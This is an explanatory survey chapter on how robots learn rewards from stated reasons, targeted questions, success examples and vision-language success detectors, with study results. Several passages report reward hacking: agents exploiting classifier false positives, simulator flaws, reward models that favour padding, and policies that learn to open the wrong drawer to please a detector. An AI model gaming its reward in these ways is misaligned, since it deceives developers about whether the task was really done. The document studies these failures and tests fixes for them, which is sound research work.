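The main test used ManiSkill, a robot simulator. Two cubes of different sizes lie on a table, and the robot has to pick up, place, push or pull the larger one. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking up and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured reward accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the better trajectory the higher reward. The table shows results for models trained on two tasks, except in the first row, where each model was trained on one. In the "measurements" columns, the model received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers.

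| Method | Pick up, measurements | Place, measurements | Pick up, images | Push, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 54% | 83% | 17% | 61% |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Rationale used as an extra score | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% | 43% | 93% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a model at 17% has plainly learned to choose by colour. The third method received the same rationales as ReCouPLe and trained the encoder to score the preferred trajectory higher along the rationale's direction, but it didn't restrict the residual. Its modest results suggest that rationales alone aren't enough and that the agent must also stop other features from explaining the choice. Removing the consistency loss from ReCouPLe had a similar effect, cutting its average accuracy after the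 swap from 87% to 73%.

With four tasks, the results were more mixed. Models that learned from images averaged 98% with the strict version and 71% with ordinary comparisons. Those that learned from measurements averaged 88% and 86%, so training on varied tasks had achieved most of the benefit without rationales.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could transfer to a new task in Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks also used in *Residual Reward Models*. They trained the model on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. They then tested it on picking and placing without a wall, which a model can in principle work out from the other three tasks by removing the wall's effect. The strict version of ReCouPLe judged 66% of the test comparisons correctly, the looser version 63%, and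 a model trained on ordinary comparisons 55%. There were only 100 test comparisons, and even the strict version got about a third of them wrong. Still, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded up to twice as often as those trained on rewards from the other methods.

The strict version suits the cubes because the two trajectories in each comparison differ in little besides the cube. Trajectories in Meta-World often differ in several ways that matter. A person might prefer one for its firmer grip when it also ends closer to the goal, and the strict version would penalise that second, legitimate difference. When the researchers gave Meta-World's better trajectories a different background colour from the worse ones and then swapped the backgrounds, the looser version did best. It scored 79% on pushing and 90% on pushing past the wall, while a model trained on comparisons alone scored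 23% and 11%.

### Where the reasons came from

A program, not a person, generated all of these reasons. For the cubes, it attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to every comparison. For Meta-World, it calculated how much each part of the simulator's reward function contributed to the preferred trajectory's lead, then picked one part at random as the reason, favoring those that contributed more. This imitates someone who usually mentions the main reason and sometimes a minor one, but every reason comes from the true reward function.

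Hwang and colleagues did test less tidy data. Replacing the one sentence about cubes with 16 paraphrases per task, such as "smaller cube is not picked", raised the strict version's accuracy on picking up from 82% to 87%. With rationales on only a quarter of the comparisons, it scored 78%, still above the 60% for comparisons alone. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised the strict version's accuracy to 91%, while an ordinary model with the same number of comparisons scored 69%.

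The experiments didn't test wrong rationales, and the method assumes that the reasons are reliable. Judging from the losses, a wrong reason could do more damage than a missing one. If someone chooses the larger box but says "because it is red", the reason loss trains the encoder to explain the choice along the direction for redness. The strict consistency loss then penalises the encoder for using size in any other direction. This matters because people sometimes misreport their reasons, unlike a program that takes them from the true reward function.

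### A robot that names what it is unsure of

People may also leave out a reason because they didn't think of it. ReCouPLe has to wait for someone to volunteer the reason, but a robot could work out what is missing and ask about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduces such a method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, which learns from demonstrations and has the robot give the explanation.

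In one example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or is too busy to pay attention to it.

The usual model of demonstrations resembles the Bradley-Terry model but covers all possible trajectories, with better ones exponentially more likely. Merker and colleagues add a number βᵢ for each feature, which measures how consistently the person attends to it:

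P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along trajectory τ, and wᵢ is its weight in the reward function. Suppose two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, and the safer one has a reward 2 higher. A person with β = 1 for that feature takes the safer path 88% of the time. A person with β = 0 takes it half the time, and so does someone who attends closely to the laptop but gives it a weight of zero. Because β and w appear only as a product, we can't tell from more demonstrations of the same kind whether a person overlooks the laptop or doesn't care about it.

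The robot can at least find out which features are in doubt. If someone is controlling the distance to the laptop, it should be similar in every demonstration, whereas a neglected distance will vary widely. The amount of variation to expect depends on the feature and the room, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible subset of the features. They recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when they didn't. The robot compares the variation in the real demonstrations with these records, calculates the probability that each set of features is the one the person neglected, and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

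The robot then says something like "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns from the original and new demonstrations together, it assigns a high β to distance to the laptop and a low β to everything else in the new ones, and does the reverse in the original ones.

In simulation, the researchers started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then added up to five targeted demonstrations. In most cases, the method recovered the reward function faster than asking about random features. The main exception was the cup's height above the table. Trajectories that accounted for the other three features also tended to stay close to the table, so neglecting the cup's height did little harm.

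### The study with a real robot

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real Franka robot arm by hand, each in three conditions. The robot either only asked for a demonstration, first showed the path it would take (a rollout), or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. Earlier demonstrations had neglected the distance to a person in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with the earlier ones and measured how much the learned reward function improved, on a scale where the difference between the worst and best trajectories is 1.

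| | No information | Rollout | Feature named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Reward differed clearly between the conditions (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < .001). Merker and colleagues give no standardised effect size, but this F value corresponds to a partial eta squared of roughly 0.58, meaning that the conditions account for over half the variation that remains after differences between participants are set aside. The absolute gap in reward between naming the feature and giving no information is 0.039, or about 4% of the range. Neither workload (F(2,22) = 0.76, p = .480) nor preference (p = .616) differed significantly.

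The result for reward depends heavily on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. It gave the named feature a high β only in the condition where it had named one, on the grounds that it couldn't know what people were attending to in the other conditions. Without that weighting, the demonstrations given after an explanation made the reward function worse (a change of −0.017). When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183). So most of the benefit seems to come from the robot knowing what a demonstration is about, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations themselves were more informative. The explanation is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to assume that a demonstration is about the named feature.

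The explanation changed how people demonstrated. In the task about the distance to the person, laptop distance varied about three times as much as in the other conditions, which fits with participants attending less to features the robot hadn't mentioned. But the named feature also varied more. The explanation didn't specify what to demonstrate, and participants understood "uncertain about distance to the laptop" in different ways. Some showed the robot how to work at a safe distance, which brought the arm closer than before, and others kept it as far away as they could.

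The study also provides little evidence about the ambiguity that motivated it. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. If a user is indifferent to a feature, the method relies mostly on the language model having already removed it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

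### Asking for a choice

Asking for another demonstration gives more work to a person who has already struggled to demonstrate everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, an October 2026 follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the robot instead shows the person two trajectories, tells them which feature to focus on, and asks which trajectory is better.

The robot starts with the weights it estimated from the demonstrations. It keeps the estimates for features that the person demonstrated well, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible. The researchers call the result an informed prior. The robot then asks about the pair of trajectories for which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty the most. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features,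 the two trajectories will tend to differ in those.

In simulations of a kitchen and a coffee table, the informed prior gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage in any one setting was 30.8%, after four questions. Explanations were less consistently useful. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, telling the simulated person to focus on it helped at first, but the score later fell. Answers that concern only the distance to a person don't show how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright.

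A user study with 12 participants tested the informed prior and the explanation, separately and together, with ten questions per task. The table compares this study's six hypotheses and workload result with the earlier study with demonstrations. Effect sizes for the later study are partial eta squared (η²).

| Hypothesis | Asking for demonstrations | Asking for choices |
|---|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the reward function | Not applicable | Supported, η² = 0.92 |
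| Explanations improve the reward function | Supported, but not with equal weighting | Supported, η² = 0.87 |
| Explanations make questions easier to answer | Not tested | Supported, η² = 0.58 |
| Explanations make the purpose of questions clearer | Not tested | Supported, η² = 0.38 |
| Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | Not tested | Not supported, η² = 0.21, p = .113 |
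| People prefer to have an explanation | Not supported | Not supported, p = .231 |
| Explanations reduce workload | Not supported, p = .480 | Lower workload, η² = 0.60 |

Explanations reduced the workload score from 25.1 to 17.2 with the informed prior and from 24.7 to 17.6 without it. A likely reason the studies' results differ is that pushing a robot arm across a table takes the same physical work whatever the robot has said, whereas choosing between two videos takes mainly attention. With explanations, physical demand averaged 31.7 for demonstrations and 3.8 for choices, although these figures come from separate groups of people.

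The benefit for the reward function again combines two effects, which the analysis doesn't separate. An explanation directs the person's attention, and it also changes how the robot interprets the answer, because the method then ignores every feature the explanation didn't name. The study also made the robot's task easier. A simulated demonstrator supplied the initial demonstrations, and the robot had exact information about which features that demonstrator had neglected. In the simulations, where the robot had to infer this, it sometimes treated a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, discarded a good estimate, and needed several answers to recover.

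In both studies, the researchers wrote a goal, read it out to participants, and measured how well the robot recovered it. This is a sensible way to check the method, but it doesn't show how well people could answer such questions about their own goals. Even with a goal supplied, one participant in the October study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

### Checking an explanation by changing the answer

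In 2023, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed REVEALE, an early system for finding out what an agent's learned reward function rewards. The agent explains the function, and a tester says whether the explanation is acceptable. If it isn't, the agent offers alternatives and uses the tester's response to correct the reward function. This only helps if the explanation accurately describes the reward function, which is hard to guarantee when that function is a large neural network.

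Developers of language models use reward models of this kind to score answers to a user's prompt. They usually train these reward models on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, so the problem of the red box arises here too. If people prefer answers that are correct but happen to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the answers it scored. A program takes two answers to the same prompt and writes short explanations of why one scored higher. Another language model then adds the feature named in an explanation to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", one explanation was that the better answer responded directly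 before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Removing the direct response from the better answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8, so the explanation passed both tests.

He and colleagues also had the program write several explanations for each pair of answers, tested them all, and trained it to favour the kind that passed. The table shows how often explanations passed in both directions for three existing reward models, on 300 pairs of answers that the program hadn't seen. The ranges cover three versions of the program, built on different language models.

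| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Training helped, but even the best version failed the test more often than it passed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better without special training. The edits are also imperfect, since a language model that removes one property from an answer can accidentally change others. To guard against this, He and colleagues marked the passages to be edited, and two other language models rated the results above 9 out of 10 on average.

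The explanations did much better on a weaker test of whether someone can predict from an explanation which answer the reward model preferred. The version that passed the editing test 48% of the time scored 92% on this one. An explanation can pass the weaker test and still fail the editing test. In the example of the boxes, "because it is red" predicts every choice in the original data, but only repainting a box reveals whether colour affected the choice.

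An explanation that passes the editing test identifies a property the reward model responds to, but people may not want the model to reward that property. The researchers used RM-Mistral's explanations to identify six properties that raised scores without improving the answer, such as padding and repeating details from the user's prompt. They added these properties to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep rejecting those answers. This raised RM-Mistral's score on a test of resistance to such tricks from 70.2 to 78.7. However, training on the same amount of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. For Skywork, the explanations added only 0.4 points over ordinary comparisons.

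### Features that nobody listed

All of these methods assume that the agent can already represent whatever the reason refers to. Merker and colleagues state this assumption in both of their studies, where the robot starts with a list of four to eight features and can be unsure only about those. If the list omits the noise of the motor, the robot will never ask about it, however much it varies.

ReCouPLe has no list of properties, so people can give reasons in their own words. Its encoder still has to find the relevant property in the data it receives. In the tests with measurements, each cube's size was one of a few numbers in the input. With images, the encoder had to learn to identify size, and after training on two tasks, its accuracy on the picking-up task was 71%, compared with 82% with measurements. RewardExplainer can also describe properties that nobody has listed, but it can check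 only those that an editor can add to or remove from an answer without changing the rest.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method for filling gaps in the list of features automatically. The robot starts with an incomplete list and learns the best reward function it can from a demonstration. The researchers then show a language model the demonstrated trajectory and the one the robot would choose, and ask which missing feature would best explain the difference. If the robot would water a plant from higher up than the person did, the model might suggest the height of the can above the pot. The model writes code to calculate this feature, the robot learns new weights, and the process repeats until the two trajectories match. In three small grid worlds, the resulting reward functions scored between 0.99 and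 1 out of 1 when the researchers moved the goal. They scored 0.90 in a simulated arm task with a missing laptop feature.

Knowing when to stop is harder outside a simulator. Peng and colleagues checked whether the trajectories matched by comparing them on the true features, which the robot is supposed to be discovering. They suggest that a person could judge the match instead. The generated code, like Eureka's reward programs, can also use only the variables that the robot or simulator records.

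Even a feature with the right name may measure the wrong thing. For the October study, Merker and colleagues also ran their method on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, with distance to the stove as one of the features. The program measured that distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still record a safe distance, even though the robot had asked about the right feature and learned to give it weight.

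## Showing examples of the finished task

Someone who wants a robot to drape a cloth over a table may struggle to list the features of a well-draped cloth. Demonstrating the task may be no easier, because they would have to steer the robot's arm. But they can drape the cloth themselves, with means the robot lacks, such as a second arm, and photograph the result as a success example. They can also find suitable pictures on the internet.

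The agent then has to work out which other states count as finished and which actions lead to them. Most methods treat these problems separately, first turning the examples into a reward function and then training a policy on it.

### Rewarding whatever a classifier accepts

In the simplest version, a programmer trains a classifier on pictures of success and failure. For each state s, it outputs p(s), the probability that s is a success, and the agent receives log p(s) as its reward. This reward is 0 when p(s) is 1 and −4.6 when p(s) is 0.01. The probability often rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal, so the reward can guide an agent that hasn't yet succeeded.

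The agent learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one state in 1,000, an error rate that would matter little for sorting photographs. A robot may pass through 25,000 states while learning to drape a cloth, so about 25 of them would be false successes. These earn as much reward as real successes, so training leads the agent to whichever accepted state is easiest to reach. Wrongly rejected states are less dangerous because the agent has no incentive to seek them out.

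In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out that a fixed classifier is safe only if its examples of failure cover every kind of state the agent could reach. They trained such classifiers for three tasks on a real robot arm, and the resulting policies never succeeded at any of the tasks.

### Using the agent's own states as failures

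A year earlier, *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a remedy known as VICE. It keeps retraining the classifier while the policy learns, using the user's examples as successes and the states the policy visits as failures. If the policy keeps returning to a state that the classifier wrongly accepts as a success, that state is repeatedly added to the failures and the classifier learns to reject it.

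A good policy's real successes also end up among the failures. AGILE, the instruction-following system, had the same difficulty and handled it by discarding the highest-scoring states. VICE instead builds the policy into the classifier:

D(s,a) = p(s,a) / (p(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and p(s,a) is the part the classifier learns, which is used for the reward. Real successes appear both among the examples and in the data labelled as failures, so D settles around 50% for them once the policy produces them about as often as they occur among the examples. False successes appear only in the data labelled as failures, so D falls towards zero for them.

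Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a randomly acting policy. They also trained agents on a true sparse reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
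| Walk a four-legged robot to a spot 3 metres away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder to a target, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The maze results varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage for VICE over the fixed classifier. On the other two tasks, the fixed classifier failed, and VICE did better than training on the true reward, probably because VICE's reward rises as the agent approaches the goal.

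Success examples also don't show how often the agent should succeed. In these results, the agent tried to be in a successful state at every step. Fu and colleagues derived another version for agents that need to succeed only once. When a robot arm threw a block at a target, the block's closest distance to the target was 0.25 with this version and 0.36 with the first, although its average distance over the attempt was about the same.

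Thousands of examples are a lot to ask of a user. Singh and colleagues reduced the number to 80 per task by also having the user label some states during training. At regular intervals, the robot showed the user the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the user marked whether it was one. This worked better than the usual practice of asking about the most uncertain state. It is more useful to check the states that the classifier accepts because only those can be false successes.

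| Success rate on a real robot, 10 trials | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book into a gap on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The robot asked between 25 and 75 questions per task and learned each one in one and a half to four hours. The shelf had several gaps, and the examples showed books in different ones. The robot learned to use whichever gap was nearest, which it couldn't have done from a single picture of the goal.

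### Predicting future success

VICE still trains both a classifier that produces a reward and a policy that maximises it, and each changes while the other is learning. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, removed the separate reward function. They call the problem example-based control and their method recursive classification of examples (RCE). RCE trains a single classifier, C(s,a), to recognise states and actions that lead to success later.

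To define "later", imagine stopping the clock at a random moment. It stops now with probability 1 − γ, after one step with probability (1 − γ)γ, after two steps with probability (1 − γ)γ², and so on. Let P(s,a) be the probability that the task is done at that moment if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Splitting this into "now" and "afterwards" gives:

P(s,a) = (1 − γ) p(done | s) + γ E[P(s′,a′)]

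Here p(done | s) is the probability that s itself counts as finished, and E is the average over the next state s′ and the policy's next action a′. The equation has the same form as the value update in the corridor, with the term for "now" in place of the reward. But the agent can't calculate that term, because nobody has told it which states count as finished.

The classifier gets round this. Its negative examples are all the state-action pairs in the agent's records, and its positive examples are the pairs that led to success. Suppose one pair makes up a fraction d of the records. With suitable weights, it counts d times as a negative example and d × P(s,a) times as a positive one. The best classifier outputs the positive share:

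C(s,a) = P(s,a) / (P(s,a) + 1)

Rearranging this gives P(s,a) = C(s,a) / (1 − C(s,a)). The classifier's odds are therefore the probability of future success.

One obstacle remains. The user has supplied only final states, so there is no collection of pairs that led to success. RCE assembles one from two sources, which correspond to the two terms of the equation for P(s,a):

- Each success example gets the label 1 and the weight 1 − γ. The examples include no actions, so the agent fills in the action that its current policy would take there.
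- For each recorded transition, the agent looks up the odds at the next step, w = C(s′,a′) / (1 − C(s′,a′)). It then trains C(s,a) toward the label γw / (1 + γw), with the weight 1 + γw. This is the same as counting the pair once as a failure and γw times as a success.

Together they produce the update:

C(s,a) / (1 − C(s,a)) = (1 − γ) p(done | s) + γ E[w]

The agent never has to work out p(done | s), because including the examples in the training data accounts for that term. Meanwhile, the policy learns to choose the actions with the highest C.

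(Strictly, the success examples' weight should include a constant, the share of the provider's states in which the task was done. RCE leaves it out. This multiplies all the odds by the same number, so the best action stays the same.)

### A drawer with three positions

Suppose a drawer can be closed, ajar or open. Pulling moves it from closed to ajar, then from ajar to open, where it stays. Every success example shows an open drawer, and γ is 0.9. The odds in the table start at zero, and each later row shows the odds for every column recalculated from the row above, with the constant included.

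| Odds after "pull" | Closed | Ajar | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pass 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Pass 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Pass 10 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Final odds | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Final classifier output, C | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

On the first pass, only the success examples have an effect, and they raise the odds for "open" by 1 − γ, or 0.1. On the second, the transition from ajar to open raises the odds for "ajar" by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The final odds match the three values in the corridor, although nobody has written a reward function here. If the agent waits one step before pulling the closed drawer, the odds are 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, compared with 0.81 for pulling at once, so the policy learns not to wait.

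By the end, the labels match the classifier's outputs. For example, the transition from closed to ajar has w = 0.9, so its label is 0.81/1.81, or 0.45, which is already the classifier's output.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that these updates converge if the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and in their experiments the classifier's probabilities were not well calibrated even when the policies worked.

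### Tests with 200 examples

The main experiments used seven simulated tasks. In five tasks from the Meta-World collection, a robot arm opened a drawer, pushed a puck, lifted an object, closed a box or moved an object between bins. In the other two, a robot hand opened a door or hammered in a nail. Each agent received 200 success examples and no reward.

The competing methods included VICE and several others that first learn a reward function. Another, SQIL, skips that stage by giving a reward of 1 for every success example and 0 for every state the agent visits. RCE did best on all seven tasks, and no other method made any progress on moving the object between bins or on hammering. SQIL came closest, but made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

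Some tasks needed far fewer examples. RCE performed comparably with 20 examples for pushing and one for opening the drawer. But it failed when Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with states from whole demonstrations, presumably because it then treated reaching for the drawer as success too.

RCE could also learn from images. In one task, the arm learned to reach for an object even though the object's size changed on every attempt, so it could never reproduce any of the examples exactly. But RCE and every other method failed on image versions of the seven main tasks.

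The comparison with SQIL may exaggerate the benefit of recursive classification. RCE calculated its labels from predictions both one and ten steps ahead, which substantially improved its results on two of the three tasks where the researchers tested this. Their version of SQIL used only predictions one step ahead. In 2024, another group found that SQIL almost always did better than RCE, including on tasks adapted from the 2021 experiments.

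### What the examples don't reveal about their provider

Success examples show where a task ended well but not how often it ended badly. Suppose someone puts things away on two shelves and supplies 100 examples of success, 80 on the high shelf and 20 on the low one. They may have tried the high shelf 160 times and the low one 20 times, so that the high shelf works half the time and the low one always does. But they could have supplied the same 100 examples after trying the high shelf 80 times and the low one 40 times, so that the high shelf always works and the low one works half the time.

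This is reward ambiguity, and Eysenbach and colleagues trace it to Bayes' rule:

p(done | s) = p(done) × p(s | done) / p(s)

The examples give p(s | done), the share of successes that occurred in state s. But p(s), how often the provider was in s at all, can't be determined from the examples, so any method that learns from them has to assume something about it.

RCE assumes that the person providing the success examples visited each state as often as it occurs in the agent's own records. Earlier methods made the same assumption without stating it. If 80% of the person's examples show the high shelf and 20% show the low one, but the robot makes 80% of its shelf visits to the low shelf, dividing each shelf's share of the examples by its share of the robot's visits gives 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the high shelf and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the low one. The robot therefore treats the high shelf as 16 times as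 likely to count as success, even if the person used it only because it was at eye level.

The alternative is to prepare for the worst case. An imaginary opponent chooses the p(s) that makes the agent's policy look as bad as possible, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. The opponent gives little credit for success examples that the policy reaches often, and more for those it neglects. Apart from a constant, the policy's score is then:

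(Σ √(q(s) × p(s | done)))²

where q(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. If we count only the time at the shelves, the scores are:

| Policy | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| Always the low shelf | 0.20 |
| Always the high shelf | 0.80 |
| Each shelf half the time | 0.90 |
| High shelf 80%, low shelf 20% | 1.00 |

The best policy copies the proportions in the examples, which minimises the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions. It still works to some extent if half the examples are mislabelled. But it also puts a fifth of the objects on the low shelf, even when the high one may have been just as good. It can't match the proportions exactly, because an agent has to spend some of its time getting to the shelves.

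Although the experiments didn't solve this worst-case problem directly, Eysenbach and colleagues observed that RCE moves toward its solution when the agent keeps collecting new data. In a small navigation task with two groups of success states, an agent trained on fixed records went straight to the nearer group, while one that kept adding its own trajectories learned to visit both. Each visit to a success state adds another copy of it to the records, which lowers the classifier's output there. They proved that the worst-case solution is a stable point of this process, but only under assumptions that most real tasks violate, and they didn't prove that an agent will reach it.

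### Finding success without inflating its value

A success example also doesn't show the steps that led to it. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* that a picture of a loaded dishwasher contains nothing about the long series of actions that loaded it. One response is to learn a backward model from the goal state. Their method, VPACE, instead adds success examples for simple skills that many tasks share, namely reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. The agent learns a separate policy for each skill and one for the main task. During training, a scheduler switches between these policies within an attempt, so the robot might reach, then grasp, then try the main task. Every policy learns from all the resulting data.

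This varied behaviour caused a new problem. The agent could overestimate the value of unfamiliar states, rating them above success, and then prefer them to the goal. In a block-stacking task, for instance, it grasped both blocks at once. When it had to insert a block into a slot, it almost inserted the wrong block.

VPACE's solution relies on the fact that nothing should be worth more than having succeeded. It uses SQIL's rewards and treats each success example as a state that leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, a finished state is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and a drawer that is one pull from open should be worth 9. VPACE takes the average value of the success examples as an upper limit and adds a penalty to the training loss:

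penalty = λ × (estimate − upper limit)², if the estimate is above the limit

A similar term penalises estimates below the lowest possible value. Ablett and colleagues set λ = 10, so an estimate of 12 for the nearly open drawer adds 10 × 2² = 40 to the loss. An estimate of 9.5 is also wrong but adds no penalty.

VPACE learned faster than the other methods across 19 simulated tasks. The extra skills helped throughout, while the penalty mattered mainly in the block tasks, where performance without it got worse during training. A real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, using 50 examples per task or skill. Collecting all the examples took less than a minute. SQIL alone learned neither task.

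RCE doesn't need the penalty, because its labels for ordinary transitions can never exceed the label for a success example. That makes it more surprising that SQIL did better even without the penalty. Ablett and colleagues also ran RCE's original code on the original tasks and got similar or worse results, so their changes to the tasks don't explain RCE's poor performance.

Whole demonstrations also lowered VPACE's peak performance. The researchers suspect that the agent collected reward for imitating intermediate states and never finished the task. An agent with the same extra skills but only the true sparse reward never completed either of the two hardest tasks. Success examples can therefore be more useful than a correct reward that the agent rarely receives.

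Some of the policies succeeded in ways that would break a real robot. In the original door and hammer tasks, they hit the door handle without grasping it and threw the hammer. These movements exploited flaws in the simulator but still produced the final states shown in the examples. Examples of a finished task can't rule out such abrupt movements because they show only the final state. Ablett and colleagues redesigned the controls to prevent them.

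### Success detectors in 2026

These methods need new examples for every task. Developers now also use vision-language models as general success detectors. Unlike VICE's classifier, these models normally stay fixed while the policy learns.

The detectors' mistakes can be obvious to a person. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer, and 2 out of 5 to one that had succeeded. These are selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

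Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SOLE-R1* that policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro quickly learned to exploit such errors. They trained a smaller model on videos that included artificial failures. In simulation, they inserted random actions into successful trajectories, and for real robots they played parts of successful videos backward to show progress being undone. Robots that started with random movements and used only this model's rewards learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for each of the other models tested. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the model's own developers, and the robots still failed on 16 tasks.

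*CriticHack*, an October preprint by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed error measurements. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes it opened the upper one instead. The detector, Robometer, seemed accurate by the usual test. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of the failed attempts achieved very little and were easy to reject. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

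*Robometer* recommends ending an attempt once its success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this rule accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the attempts that opened only the wrong drawer. A stricter threshold helped in *VLAW*, but it is unlikely to solve this problem because the failures often score higher than the successes.

Luo and colleagues then trained policies on Robometer's scores and, for comparison, on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. They also ran the policies on a real robot.

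| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer only | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer with other drawers reset | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

A developer who watched only the success rate would conclude that training on Robometer had worked. RoboReward 8B, Lee and colleagues' larger model, had the same effect in simulation.

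The explanation doesn't require the detector to prefer the wrong drawer. Training methods of this kind usually penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty changes the frequency of each kind of attempt according to its score:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and attempts that opened only the wrong drawer 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32. Both therefore became more common at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing.

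This gives developers a test they can run before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they would replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task with three arrangements, they correctly identified the only one in which training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. The rate of wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

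The last row of the table shows their fix. After each attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position and renders the scene again, and Robometer scores the new images. The robot then earns nothing for opening the upper drawer. This method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training, since nobody can reset a real kitchen for every score. A classifier trained for the drawer task on labelled outcomes also raised success without making the robot open the wrong drawer more often. Outside a simulator, a person would have to supply those labels.

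## Predicting the steps that came before a goal or a reward

The last few steps before a success are often easy to work out. If a dishwasher is full, somebody put in the final plate, and before that there was a gap in the rack. A backward model predicts these earlier steps. An agent can feed each prediction back into the model to imagine a whole trajectory that ends in success, even if it has never succeeded.

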